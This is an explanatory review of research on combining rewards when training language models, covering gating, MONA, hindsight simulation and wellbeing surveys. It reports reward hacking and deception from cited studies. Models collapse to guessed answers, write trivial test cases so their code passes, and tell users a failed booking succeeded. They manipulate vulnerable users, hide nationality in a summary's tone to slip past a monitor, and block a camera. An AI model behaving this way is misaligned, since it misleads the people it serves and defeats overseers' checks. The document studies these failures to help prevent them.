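The main experiments trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with known answers. The second reward favored either responses shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) or negative final answers. A developer might reasonably want brevity, and some correct solutions are short. The reward for negative answers imitates a flaw in a grading program, since only about 5% of the problems have negative answers.

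Li and colleagues tested the trained models on about 1,500 new problems. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct. The "correct and short" column gives the share of individual answers that are both.

| Training reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Average tokens, with brevity reward | Correct and short | Solved, with negative-answer reward |
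|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 second reward | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| Worst-of rule | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 | 0.051 |
| Constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 | 0.040 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

Most of the rules produced a model that filled in an answer template with a guessed number. In one example, the smaller model had to find the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. The version trained on the sum answered "1" in eight tokens, while the version trained with the gate worked through the powers and correctly answered 4.

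Training on the equal sum raised the combined score. The resulting model was correct on 20.7% of individual attempts and short on 100%, for a total of 1.21. The gated model was correct on 43.8% and short on 70.5%, for a total of 1.14. Ranking the two by total alone would therefore favor the equal-sum model, which guessed.

The programming results were similar. The primary reward was for passing all the tests, and the second was for running in under either 60 or 3 milliseconds. No correct program met the 3-millisecond limit. The larger model solved 59.3% of the problems when trained on correctness alone, 35.0% when the 60-millisecond reward was added, and 10.8% when the 3-millisecond reward was added instead. With the gate, it solved 59.5% and 58.5%, respectively. Gated training with the 60-millisecond reward also produced faster programs than training on correctness alone, averaging 434 milliseconds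 instead of 486.

The severity of the collapse depends partly on how hard the problems were for the models at the start. In the main mathematics experiments, a model could write at most 512 tokens, and the untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 497. It probably hit this limit on many problems, which made quick guesses relatively attractive from the beginning.

A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a limit of 4,096 tokens did better under the brevity reward. It answered 57.9% of attempts correctly when trained on the sum, compared with 66.3% for the gate and 70.8% for correctness alone. Li and colleagues also trained two Llama models on problems matched to their ability, which they already answered correctly about half the time. With the brevity reward, the 8-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of between 55% and 62% under the sum and the worst-of rule, not far below the 63% it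 had under the gate. Training on correctness alone gave 77%.

But the reward for negative answers still ruined both Llama models under every rule except the gate. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the sum of the rewards kept up with the correctness-only version for most of training, then fell to 4.4%. A developer who checked halfway through would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Why the worst-of rule and the constraint failed

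The theorem doesn't cover the worst-of rule, because that rule gives a short wrong answer a score of zero. With rewards of 0 or 1, the rule gives 1 to answers that are both correct and short, and 0 to all others. In the simple model, guessing and careful work earn both rewards together equally often, so the rule doesn't favor careful work.

Li and colleagues point out that, with the negative-answer reward, the worst-of rule could reward the smaller Qwen model only on the 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. Its progress stalled, and it solved 38.7% of the problems, compared with 48.1% when trained on correctness alone. The larger model collapsed, giving negative answers 76% of the time.

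They don't separately explain the failure with brevity, but their results suggest an explanation. The worst-of score is the share of answers that are both correct and short. Training the larger model on that score raised the score to 20.5%, whereas training with the gate raised it to 33.2%. So training on the worst-of score failed to find a solution that does much better on that same score.

The untrained model gave a correct, short answer only 0.3% of the time. It could improve quickly by guessing, which was right about a fifth of the time. The better route was to learn to solve problems at length and then learn to shorten the solutions. The worst-of rule doesn't reward the first stage of this route because it gives no credit for long correct solutions, while the gate gives them partial credit.

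The worst-of rule causes this problem when it is used in training, but not necessarily when it is used to choose among trained models. If a company had trained all the versions in the table and chosen the one with the highest worst-of score, it would have chosen the gated model.

The constraint failed in a similar way. Li and colleagues adapted it from work by Ted Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), who proposed constrained training as a remedy for the over-optimisation of reward models. In the adapted version, the developer maximises correctness but requires at least half the answers to be short. The training reward is

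correctness + v × brevity

where v rises while too few answers are short and falls once enough of them are. When almost every answer was short, v dropped to zero within about twenty steps. From then on, only correctness counted, but the larger Qwen model kept guessing.

The gated model met the same requirement with more than twice the accuracy, so the constraint didn't rule out higher accuracy. The less accurate model had probably almost stopped writing long solutions by the time v reached zero, which left training with few or none to reinforce. If so, a floor on a secondary index can do lasting damage during training even though it has no effect once the index is high enough.

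The constraint worked better for the Llama models with the brevity reward, where accuracy stayed above 60%. Laidlaw and colleagues criticize constrained training more generally for shifting the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. The threshold of one half in this experiment is one such choice.

### Why smaller weights often only delayed the collapse

Giving the second reward less weight seems an obvious solution. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and a group contains one long correct answer, one short wrong answer and six answers that earn no reward. The correct answer then has an advantage of 2.63 and the short wrong answer has one of −0.08, so training slightly discourages the short wrong answer.

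If the question is harder and none of the eight answers is correct, the short one scores 0.1 and the others score 0, which gives the short one an advantage of 2.65. A weight of 0.001 would give it the same advantage. The weight therefore protects correctness only in groups with at least one correct answer.

Before training, the larger Qwen model got only 4.8% of its attempts right, so on average at least two-thirds of the groups of eight would contain no correct answer. Training would strongly reinforce any short answer in those groups.

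Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the negative-answer reward with the smaller model. Every weight led to nearly 100% negative answers, although the collapse came later with smaller weights. With the larger model, a weight of 0.1 was safe for the negative-answer reward but not for brevity. Developers therefore can't assume that a weight that works in one setting will work in another.

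GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes part of the problem. In the simple model, training without that division favours careful work whenever the weight on brevity is less than ρ times the weight on correctness, or 30% of it at ρ = 0.3. When no answer can earn both rewards, GRPO lowers that limit to 21% if training starts from a favourable point. From an unfavourable starting point, even a weight of 0.1% leads to guessing.

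Li and colleagues also tested Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division, but only with equal weights, which failed in all the Qwen experiments. Dr.GRPO might work better with a small weight, though the result would still depend on how hard the questions were.

### Standardising, dropping and balancing rewards

MO-GRPO, a method by Yuki Ichihara and colleagues (2026), standardises each reward separately within the group before adding them. This stops one reward from dominating just because its values vary more. For example, if lengths vary by hundreds of tokens while correctness varies between 0 and 1, the unadjusted total would mostly reflect length.

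However, standardising each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, also gives more credit to rare successes. Suppose four of eight answers are long and correct, one is short and wrong, and three receive no reward. Ordinary GRPO, applied to an equally weighted sum of the rewards, gives each of the five rewarded answers an advantage of 0.77. MO-GRPO gives the short wrong answer 1.65 and each correct answer 0.62.

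In Li and colleagues' experiments, MO-GRPO did no better than summing the rewards. The larger Qwen model solved 21.7% of the mathematics problems with the brevity reward and 2.1% with the negative-answer reward. MO-GRPO does slightly better in the simple model. With ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.2, it still favours careful work from some starting points, whereas ordinary GRPO always moves to guessing.

Another approach is to leave out some criteria at random, so that the model can't rely on satisfying the easy ones. Minglai Yang and colleagues (2026) proposed this method, called Rubric Dropout, for training in which a list of criteria determines the reward. Li and colleagues adapted it by dropping the second reward from half the groups and keeping correctness in all of them. On average, this resembles a weighted sum that weights correctness three times as heavily as the second reward.

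The adapted method preserved nearly all of the larger Qwen model's accuracy with the negative-answer reward, but with the brevity reward, accuracy was 20.3% instead of 50.3%. On the smaller model, the method failed with both rewards. When Li and colleagues trained both models with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers together, accuracy fell below 2% on each. These tests used only one or two secondary rewards, so they are weaker evidence about long lists of criteria, where a single easy item might not matter much.

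Roland Pihlakas and co-authors have built benchmarks that test the skill of keeping several needs in balance instead of maximising any one of them. This is closer to the target ranges discussed earlier than to the rewards used by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues' brevity reward had an upper limit of 200 tokens but no lower limit, so a nine-token guess earned as much as a compact solution. A target of 50 to 200 tokens would have excluded those guesses, although a model could still have padded them with meaningless text.

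### What a gate requires

Li and colleagues call their method trust-anchored gating. With correctness as the primary reward, the training score is

correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

In the main experiments, λ was 1. A correct short answer scored 1, a correct long answer scored 0.5 and a wrong answer of any length scored 0. If a group contained no correct answers, every score was 0, so the model couldn't learn from that group to guess. In the simple model, Li and colleagues prove that this rule leads to careful work from any starting point if ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

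The protection came with lower accuracy. With the brevity reward, the larger Qwen model solved 58.1% of the problems instead of 63.4%, though its answers were 44% shorter. When Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% when correctness was the only reward.

Wrong answers became shorter too. About 7% of the smaller model's answers were short and wrong after training on correctness alone, compared with about 39% after training with the gate. The gate gives no credit for such answers, so the model probably learnt to be brief from its correct answers and then did the same on problems it couldn't solve. A study companion trained with a gate might likewise become more agreeable even in conversations where its students made no progress.

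Designers must also decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues train a copy of the original model on each reward separately for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has drifted from the original, and choose the reward that causes the least drift. The idea is that a model using a shortcut tends to drift further, because shortcuts often involve behaviour that the original model would almost never produce, such as giving the same negative number as the answer to every question.

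Drift is the KL divergence per token, measured on text from the newly trained copy. For the larger Qwen model, the brevity reward produced a drift of 4.18 and the correctness reward 1.01. Measuring on the original model's text would have reversed the ranking, with 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, because the original model almost never writes the new kind of answer. On the new copies' text, the correctness reward produced the least drift in every test.

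But a reward can cause little drift without being important. Suppose a company rewarded its study companion for replying in the student's own language, which the companion already did almost every time. Training on that reward would hardly change the model, so the method could select it as the primary reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective. A company that knows what matters most could name its primary reward itself and skip the trial runs.

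They also note that the method assumes one reward deserves priority, so it doesn't suit a designer with several equally important aims. Their proofs cover only two rewards, each of which the system either earns or doesn't.

The larger limitation for layered objectives is that correctness, which an answer key or program tests measured reliably, was both the primary reward and the test of success. The experiments therefore show how an added reward can interfere with a reliable one, but not whether several unreliable metrics can compensate for each other's flaws. None of the rewards measured wellbeing, and all were available as soon as the model had answered, whereas the study companion's gate would have to rely on progress that students reported six months later.

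### Several reward models for the same goal

Earlier experiments started with an unreliable reward and tried to make it safer. After Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that optimising against one reward model eventually lowered the true score, researchers tried using several. In a reward-model ensemble, separately trained models score the same answer, and training uses a combined score, such as the average or the lowest.

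Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2024 that ensembles of reward models help reduce over-optimisation. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Li and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the models in an ensemble share systematic errors. According to the theory of correlated errors, extra metrics help least when errors are shared in this way.

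Ensembles use the worst-of rule for a different purpose. Their members all estimate the same quality, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong, and using the lowest score guards against errors. Correctness and brevity are different qualities, so a long correct answer can deserve a high score for correctness and a low score for brevity. The rule's success with ensembles is therefore weak evidence that it would work for the study companion's indices.

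*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also found limited benefits from ensembles. In one chatbot test, which again used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, the ensemble improved only slightly on the original chatbot's true reward. It also did worse than the paper's own method when Liu and colleagues assumed the least favourable true reward consistent with the proxy.

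### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues build on the idea that a proxy is most trustworthy near the behaviour for which designers chose it. Earlier experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues show why the measure of "near" matters. In one, a simulated system gave insulin to people with diabetes, and the proxy overemphasised the cost of insulin. Action by action, giving slightly less insulin each time looked almost the same as the original behaviour, but it eventually moved patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

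Penalising differences in actions didn't help. Even at the best penalty strength, the true reward was −73.4, compared with −72.6 for the original system (both in thousands, with higher numbers better). Penalising differences in the mix of situations and actions raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 that the system reached when trained directly on the true reward.

In a simulated pandemic, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, the best penalty for departing from known behaviour raised the true reward only from −12.3 to −10.2. That was about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward, which raised it to −2.7. Staying close to known behaviour still prevented a disaster in both cases.

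Liu and colleagues go further by considering every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the original behaviour. For each policy, they calculate its result under the least favourable of these rewards, then train the system to make that result as good as possible. Write r for the correlation, G for the gain on the proxy and D for the departure from the original mix of situations and actions, using the same measure as Laidlaw and colleagues. With gains in standard deviations,

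worst-case true gain = r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

A policy can't raise the proxy by G without departing from the original behaviour by at least G², and the formula penalises only the departure beyond that. If r = 0.8, G = 1 and D = 1.2, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.53, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guarantees 0.43. If D rose to 3 with no further gain on the proxy, the worst case would be slightly worse than the original behaviour.

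A second version of the method is closer to a layered objective. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. For traffic control, the features might include commute time, speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The method trains the system against the least favourable weights consistent with the proxy. A company that trusted its list of indices but had no good way to choose the weights could use a similar approach.

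Liu and colleagues compared the methods in the chatbot test and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and tomato watering. Their systems had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and competitive true rewards. The least favourable weights also showed which features a policy was neglecting, which could help designers revise the proxy.

The worst-case calculation excludes cases where the trained system did something the original system never did. In those cases, the correlation doesn't limit the true reward, which could be arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues report how often these cases occurred, but a good worst-case result still doesn't cover them. More careful training of the component that detects unfamiliar behaviour made them much rarer.

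Designers must also set the correlation in advance, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best value. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control. Too high a value excludes some of the rewards the system needs protection from, while too low a value can make it overly cautious.

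The version with known features performed best when the true reward used only those features. It did worse when the true reward also included features absent during training, whereas the general version lost little. For the study companion, uncertainty about how much satisfaction and progress matter would be easier to handle than a missing measure of students' sleep.

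## Training experiments that change when feedback is given

Li and colleagues scored each answer as soon as the model had written it. Other researchers have had judges either see some consequences before rating a reply or estimate them. Showing judges simulated consequences made shopping chatbots much more honest. In other experiments, though, models learnt to game the consequences themselves, which is why one method keeps outcomes out of the score.

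### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Someone who rates advice as soon as they get it has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training on ratings therefore rewards chatbots for raising people's expectations. Their alternative, hindsight simulation, shows raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

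Their main experiment used an imaginary marketplace. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose from three. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Training had three steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what, if anything, to buy.
2. The customer says which shop gave the more satisfactory service. In the hindsight version, a language model first simulates what happens after the purchase, for example whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
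3. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of reply that customers preferred.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customers and simulated the outcomes. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Liang and colleagues measured actual usefulness by giving each decision a utility score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the required feature is 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

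The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter chatbot, with satisfaction and utility both on a scale from −1 to 1. The PPO algorithm trains the chatbot using a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the customers' choices.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
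| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable, because that is the only outcome that scores below zero. Hindsight feedback made the average utility positive but lowered satisfaction by the equivalent of a drop from 4.9 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. A company that compared the two chatbots on satisfaction alone would have released the one with lower utility.

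Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the chatbots recommended restaurants or online courses. The effects of the shopping training carried over to unrelated tests. On one set of tests for made-up facts, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots on 200 real people. Each participant received a shopping scenario and a requirement, asked one of the chatbots questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learnt whether the product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating.

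The first ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. The second ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with hindsight. The regret rates, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, were 64% and 23%.

This is good evidence that the benefit wasn't just an artifact of using simulated customers. But the purchases were hypothetical, and half the participants finished in under five minutes. The second rating therefore measures how people react when they learn that a chatbot misinformed them, not how its advice affects their lives over months.

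### What the simulator has to know

Hindsight helps partly because the simulator doesn't need access to the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot then has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, even if they contain mistakes, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change them.

However, removing the reward for lying doesn't by itself reward honesty. Suppose a simulator's only information was that 40% of televisions have 8K resolution, and it drew each outcome at random. True and false recommendations would lead to equally good simulated outcomes, so the outcomes couldn't teach the chatbot to recommend the right television. The outcomes in the shopping experiment could teach this because the relevant facts were already in the product listings.

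The simulator also has to reveal enough of those facts. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three options had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and would have been happy with the racks, never learning about the cheaper option. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the limited hindsight used in training, which didn't cover products the customer hadn't bought. They also tested a version that revealed everything about all three dishwashers, which would be much harder to do for three possible ways to spend a school year.

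For the study companion, no listing records how satisfied a student will be in three years. A simulator would have to predict it, and its predictions would have the same weaknesses as other surrogates.

Liang and colleagues also prove that raters' choices approach the ideal as hindsight covers a longer period. The possible error depends on how much weight falls on results after that period, so the period has to be much longer if distant results count for nearly as much as early ones. The proof covers the error from stopping too early and assumes that the outcomes shown are accurate.

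### When models game later feedback

Feedback given after some of an action's consequences can still miss the important ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decided. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The model learnt to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

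Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, but it illustrates a risk of adding a slightly longer horizon. That horizon may be long enough to capture the pleasure of the first cigarettes but too short to capture any of the illness that follows.

In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error, and the model learnt to tell them the booking had succeeded. Hindsight feedback would probably help here, because users eventually find out that they don't have a ticket.

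Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only a few users reward harmful advice. In therapy-like conversations, some users' background information suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these people made up 2% of users, the model learnt to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

If the study companion lowered life satisfaction by 20 points for 2% of its students, the average would fall by only 0.4 points. This is another reason to apply floors to individuals, although a floor helps only if the affected students accurately report how their lives are going.

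Williams and colleagues tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training and using other language models to filter out problematic conversations, but these remedies were only partly effective. Filtering worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language.

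Later work supports some of these findings. Liang and colleagues also found that training on immediate feedback produced false claims, and they showed in a test with real people that such claims lead to worse decisions. Anderson and colleagues report that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its chatbot too flattering. None of this shows whether a model trained on real users' ratings would single out vulnerable people.

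### Approval in place of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits how far ahead the optimiser looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so if an early action corrupts a later score, training reinforces that action. Its method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. This resembles adding a short-term index to a long-term one, except that the long-term index is always a judgement made in advance.

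In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned reward for passing them. Another language model checked that the test cases were correct, but not that they were thorough. Suppose correct test cases earn 0.1, and the program would pass 60% of a thorough set but all of a trivial one. Ordinary training compares

thorough: 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7
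trivial: 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1

and favours trivial test cases. MONA credits the test-writing step with 0.1 in both cases, so it has no such preference.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had begun to cheat. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test case ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across the experiment, the MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

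A second environment used made-up loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

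The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4 by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality didn't detect it. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The third environment was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box for extra reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the original released data. The agent with ordinary training exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

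### What MONA costs and what it misses

In the programming and loan tasks, MONA mostly gave up reward that the designers didn't want the model to earn. The loss could be greater in tasks where an unfamiliar strategy is good. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that top players at first took for a mistake. MONA would probably not have learnt that move, because an overseer would not have approved it. But Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA performs at least as well as an expert if approval correctly predicts how well that expert would do after each action.

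The quality of the approval matters too. In the grid, the researchers calculated approval from the behaviour they wanted, which a real overseer couldn't do. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to complete the task reliably, and planning further ahead made it more likely to exploit the camera.

Heath replaced this ideal approval with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour or to exploitation, and the reward was the difference between their estimates. The best version never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and usually failed the task. Heath attributes the failures to too little training, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. So the result doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe once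 the agent became competent.

MONA doesn't prevent gaming that takes only one step. A study companion trained this way could still flatter whoever approves its replies, because flattery can win approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say that other methods have to deal with sycophancy. In early 2025 they also advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking.

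### Whether later feedback adds information

The two main methods are nearly opposite. Liang and colleagues want raters to see outcomes because a chatbot can distort the raters' predictions. Farquhar and colleagues want overseers to rely on predictions instead, since a model can distort the outcomes. In another loan experiment, they based approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading the summary. The trained model learnt to sway that decision through tone, and nationality again affected the results.

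The table compares what the later part of each score was based on.

| Design | Basis of the later judgement | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation (Liang and colleagues) | Simulated outcome of a purchase, checkable against a listing | Simulated in training, 200 real people in a test |
| Advice on harmful actions (Williams and colleagues) | A simulated user's first experience of the action | Simulated only |
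| MONA (Farquhar and colleagues) | An overseer's prediction | No users |
| MONA with a separate decision-maker (Farquhar and colleagues) | Another model's decision | No users |
| Learned approval (Heath) | Predictions by trained classifiers | No users |

Only hindsight simulation clearly gave the judge useful information that it lacked at first. In that task, the chatbot could change the customer's beliefs but not the television's resolution. The closest equivalent for the study companion is an exam that students take without help. Life satisfaction is more like the loan decision, because the companion could influence the student's answer without improving the student's life.

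Asking the same person later doesn't guarantee new information. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who use AI to make up for a missing skill can gain a false sense of competence. So a student who relied on the Answerer for six months might still overrate their progress, unless an exam had shown otherwise.

None of these experiments trained a model on outcomes that real people reported later. Anderson and colleagues say that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation changed what someone did later. Even with that data, measuring the effect of a particular reply would require very large samples. Suppose one reply raises a student's progress score six months later by 0.1 points, and scores vary between students with a standard deviation of 20. To estimate that effect with a standard error of 0.05, the company would need about 320,000 students who received the reply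 and as many who didn't. If a whole new version of the companion raised progress by 5 points, 128 students in each group would give the same relative precision. Long-term outcomes are therefore much easier to use for choosing between finished versions than for training on individual replies.

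## Surveys: what wellbeing indices measure and how they can mislead

Proposals such as IEEE 7010 would judge AI systems partly by people's reports of their own wellbeing. Governments have collected such reports for years. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) reports that close to 90% of member countries were collecting data on life satisfaction by 2023. These surveys are a fairly good guide to how groups of people are doing. They are less reliable as targets, because a score can rise without anyone's life getting better.

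### Three kinds of question

The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into three components. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life or some part of it. Affect is what they feel at a particular time, such as happiness, worry or pain. Eudaimonia is the sense of living well, which includes finding one's activities worthwhile and feeling competent and autonomous. The three can diverge, as when someone caring for a sick parent has tiring, anxious days but still finds them worthwhile.

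| Component | Typical question, answered from 0 to 10 | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | How satisfied are you with life as a whole? | "These days" |
| Eudaimonia | How worthwhile are the things you do in your life? | None stated |
| Affect | How happy, worried, calm or sad did you feel? | Yesterday |
| Affect (pain) | How would you rate your pain on average? | The past seven days |

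The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends asking about life satisfaction, worthwhileness and pain in household surveys, which takes about a minute. The 2013 guidelines had included questions about how happy, worried or depressed people felt yesterday. In the annex to its new guidelines, the OECD (2025) explains that it moved such questions to an optional module partly because they need large samples. Any one person may have had an unusual day, and only a survey of at least 2,000 people, ideally 5,000, evens this out. The developer of an AI study companion with 300 users would therefore learn little from asking them once about yesterday.

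The guidelines also advise survey designers to put these questions near the start, and not straight after questions about income, discrimination or anything else that could influence the answers. Analysts should report the share of people who answer 4 or below as well as the average.

### Turning answers into one number

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. If the study companion raised life satisfaction by 0.1 points for 10,000 students and the effect lasted three years, it would produce

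0.1 × 10,000 × 3 = 3,000 WELLBYs

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so the companion's benefit would be worth about £39 million. The guidance also gives a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, the bottom of the range stays close to the value the government already puts on a year of healthy life. The top comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics has updated the £13,000 value to £15,920 in 2024 prices.

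A WELLBY total is a weighted sum over people as well as years. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes the classical utilitarian version, in which every person counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable. So if 9,800 students gained 0.1 points each and the other 200 lost 3 points each, the companion would still produce 980 − 600 = 380 WELLBYs a year. As HM Treasury states, the calculation assumes that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as one from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everybody.

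The money values also depend on the method. For sewage flooding inside a home, the WELLBY method gave £145,220 per property, while a survey that asked customers about reducing the risk of such floods gave £101,500. HM Treasury suggests the gap may arise because the first figure is based on floods people had lived through and the second on hypothetical ones.

Life satisfaction also responds weakly to small changes, which is a more basic problem for judging AI products. HM Treasury has less confidence in estimates for minor changes, such as a few more trips to the cinema, than in estimates for a change in someone's situation. It also cites evidence that genes probably account for a third to a half of the differences in wellbeing between people. An AI companion that students use for an hour a week may be more like a few extra cinema trips than a new job, so its effect on life satisfaction could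 be real but too small to detect.

Britain's Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament that a February update to the Treasury's appraisal manual reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

### Pain as felt and pain as remembered

Two indices with different horizons can conflict even when everyone answers honestly, because people remember an experience differently from how it felt at the time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. In an experiment described by Shadmehr (2013), Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked 154 patients to rate their pain every minute during the examination and to judge the total an hour later. The later judgements closely tracked the pain at its worst and in the last few minutes. The examinations lasted from 4 to 67 minutes, but their length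 made almost no difference to how much pain patients remembered.

Kahneman illustrated the result by comparing two patients, an example retold in Daily Philosophy's *The Memories of Our Experiences*. Patient A was in pain for less than ten minutes, and the examination ended while it still hurt badly. Patient B's examination lasted about three times as long and was equally painful at its worst, but the pain had faded by the end. Patient B's minute-by-minute ratings added up to more pain, yet Patient A remembered the examination as worse.

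In an experiment reported in *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, 1993), participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 participants chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and some more.

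Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried to apply this with 682 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the instrument still for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than the rest of the procedure. These patients rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group. They later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9 in the other group.

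This trial is weaker evidence for a reversal than its fame suggests. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 97 for the gentler ending and 99 for the ordinary one, so patients given the gentler ending didn't clearly suffer more in total. Patients' later ratings also correlated more strongly with average pain during the procedure (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the final minutes (0.33), and hardly at all with duration (0.10). The trial does show that the last few minutes can change how patients remember a half-hour procedure.

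Memories also affect what people do next. Of the patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst on a list of unpleasant experiences, 45% came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. The gentler ending had a less certain effect on return rates, which were 53% with it and 48% without it. Chance could explain this difference, though it became clearer once Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history.

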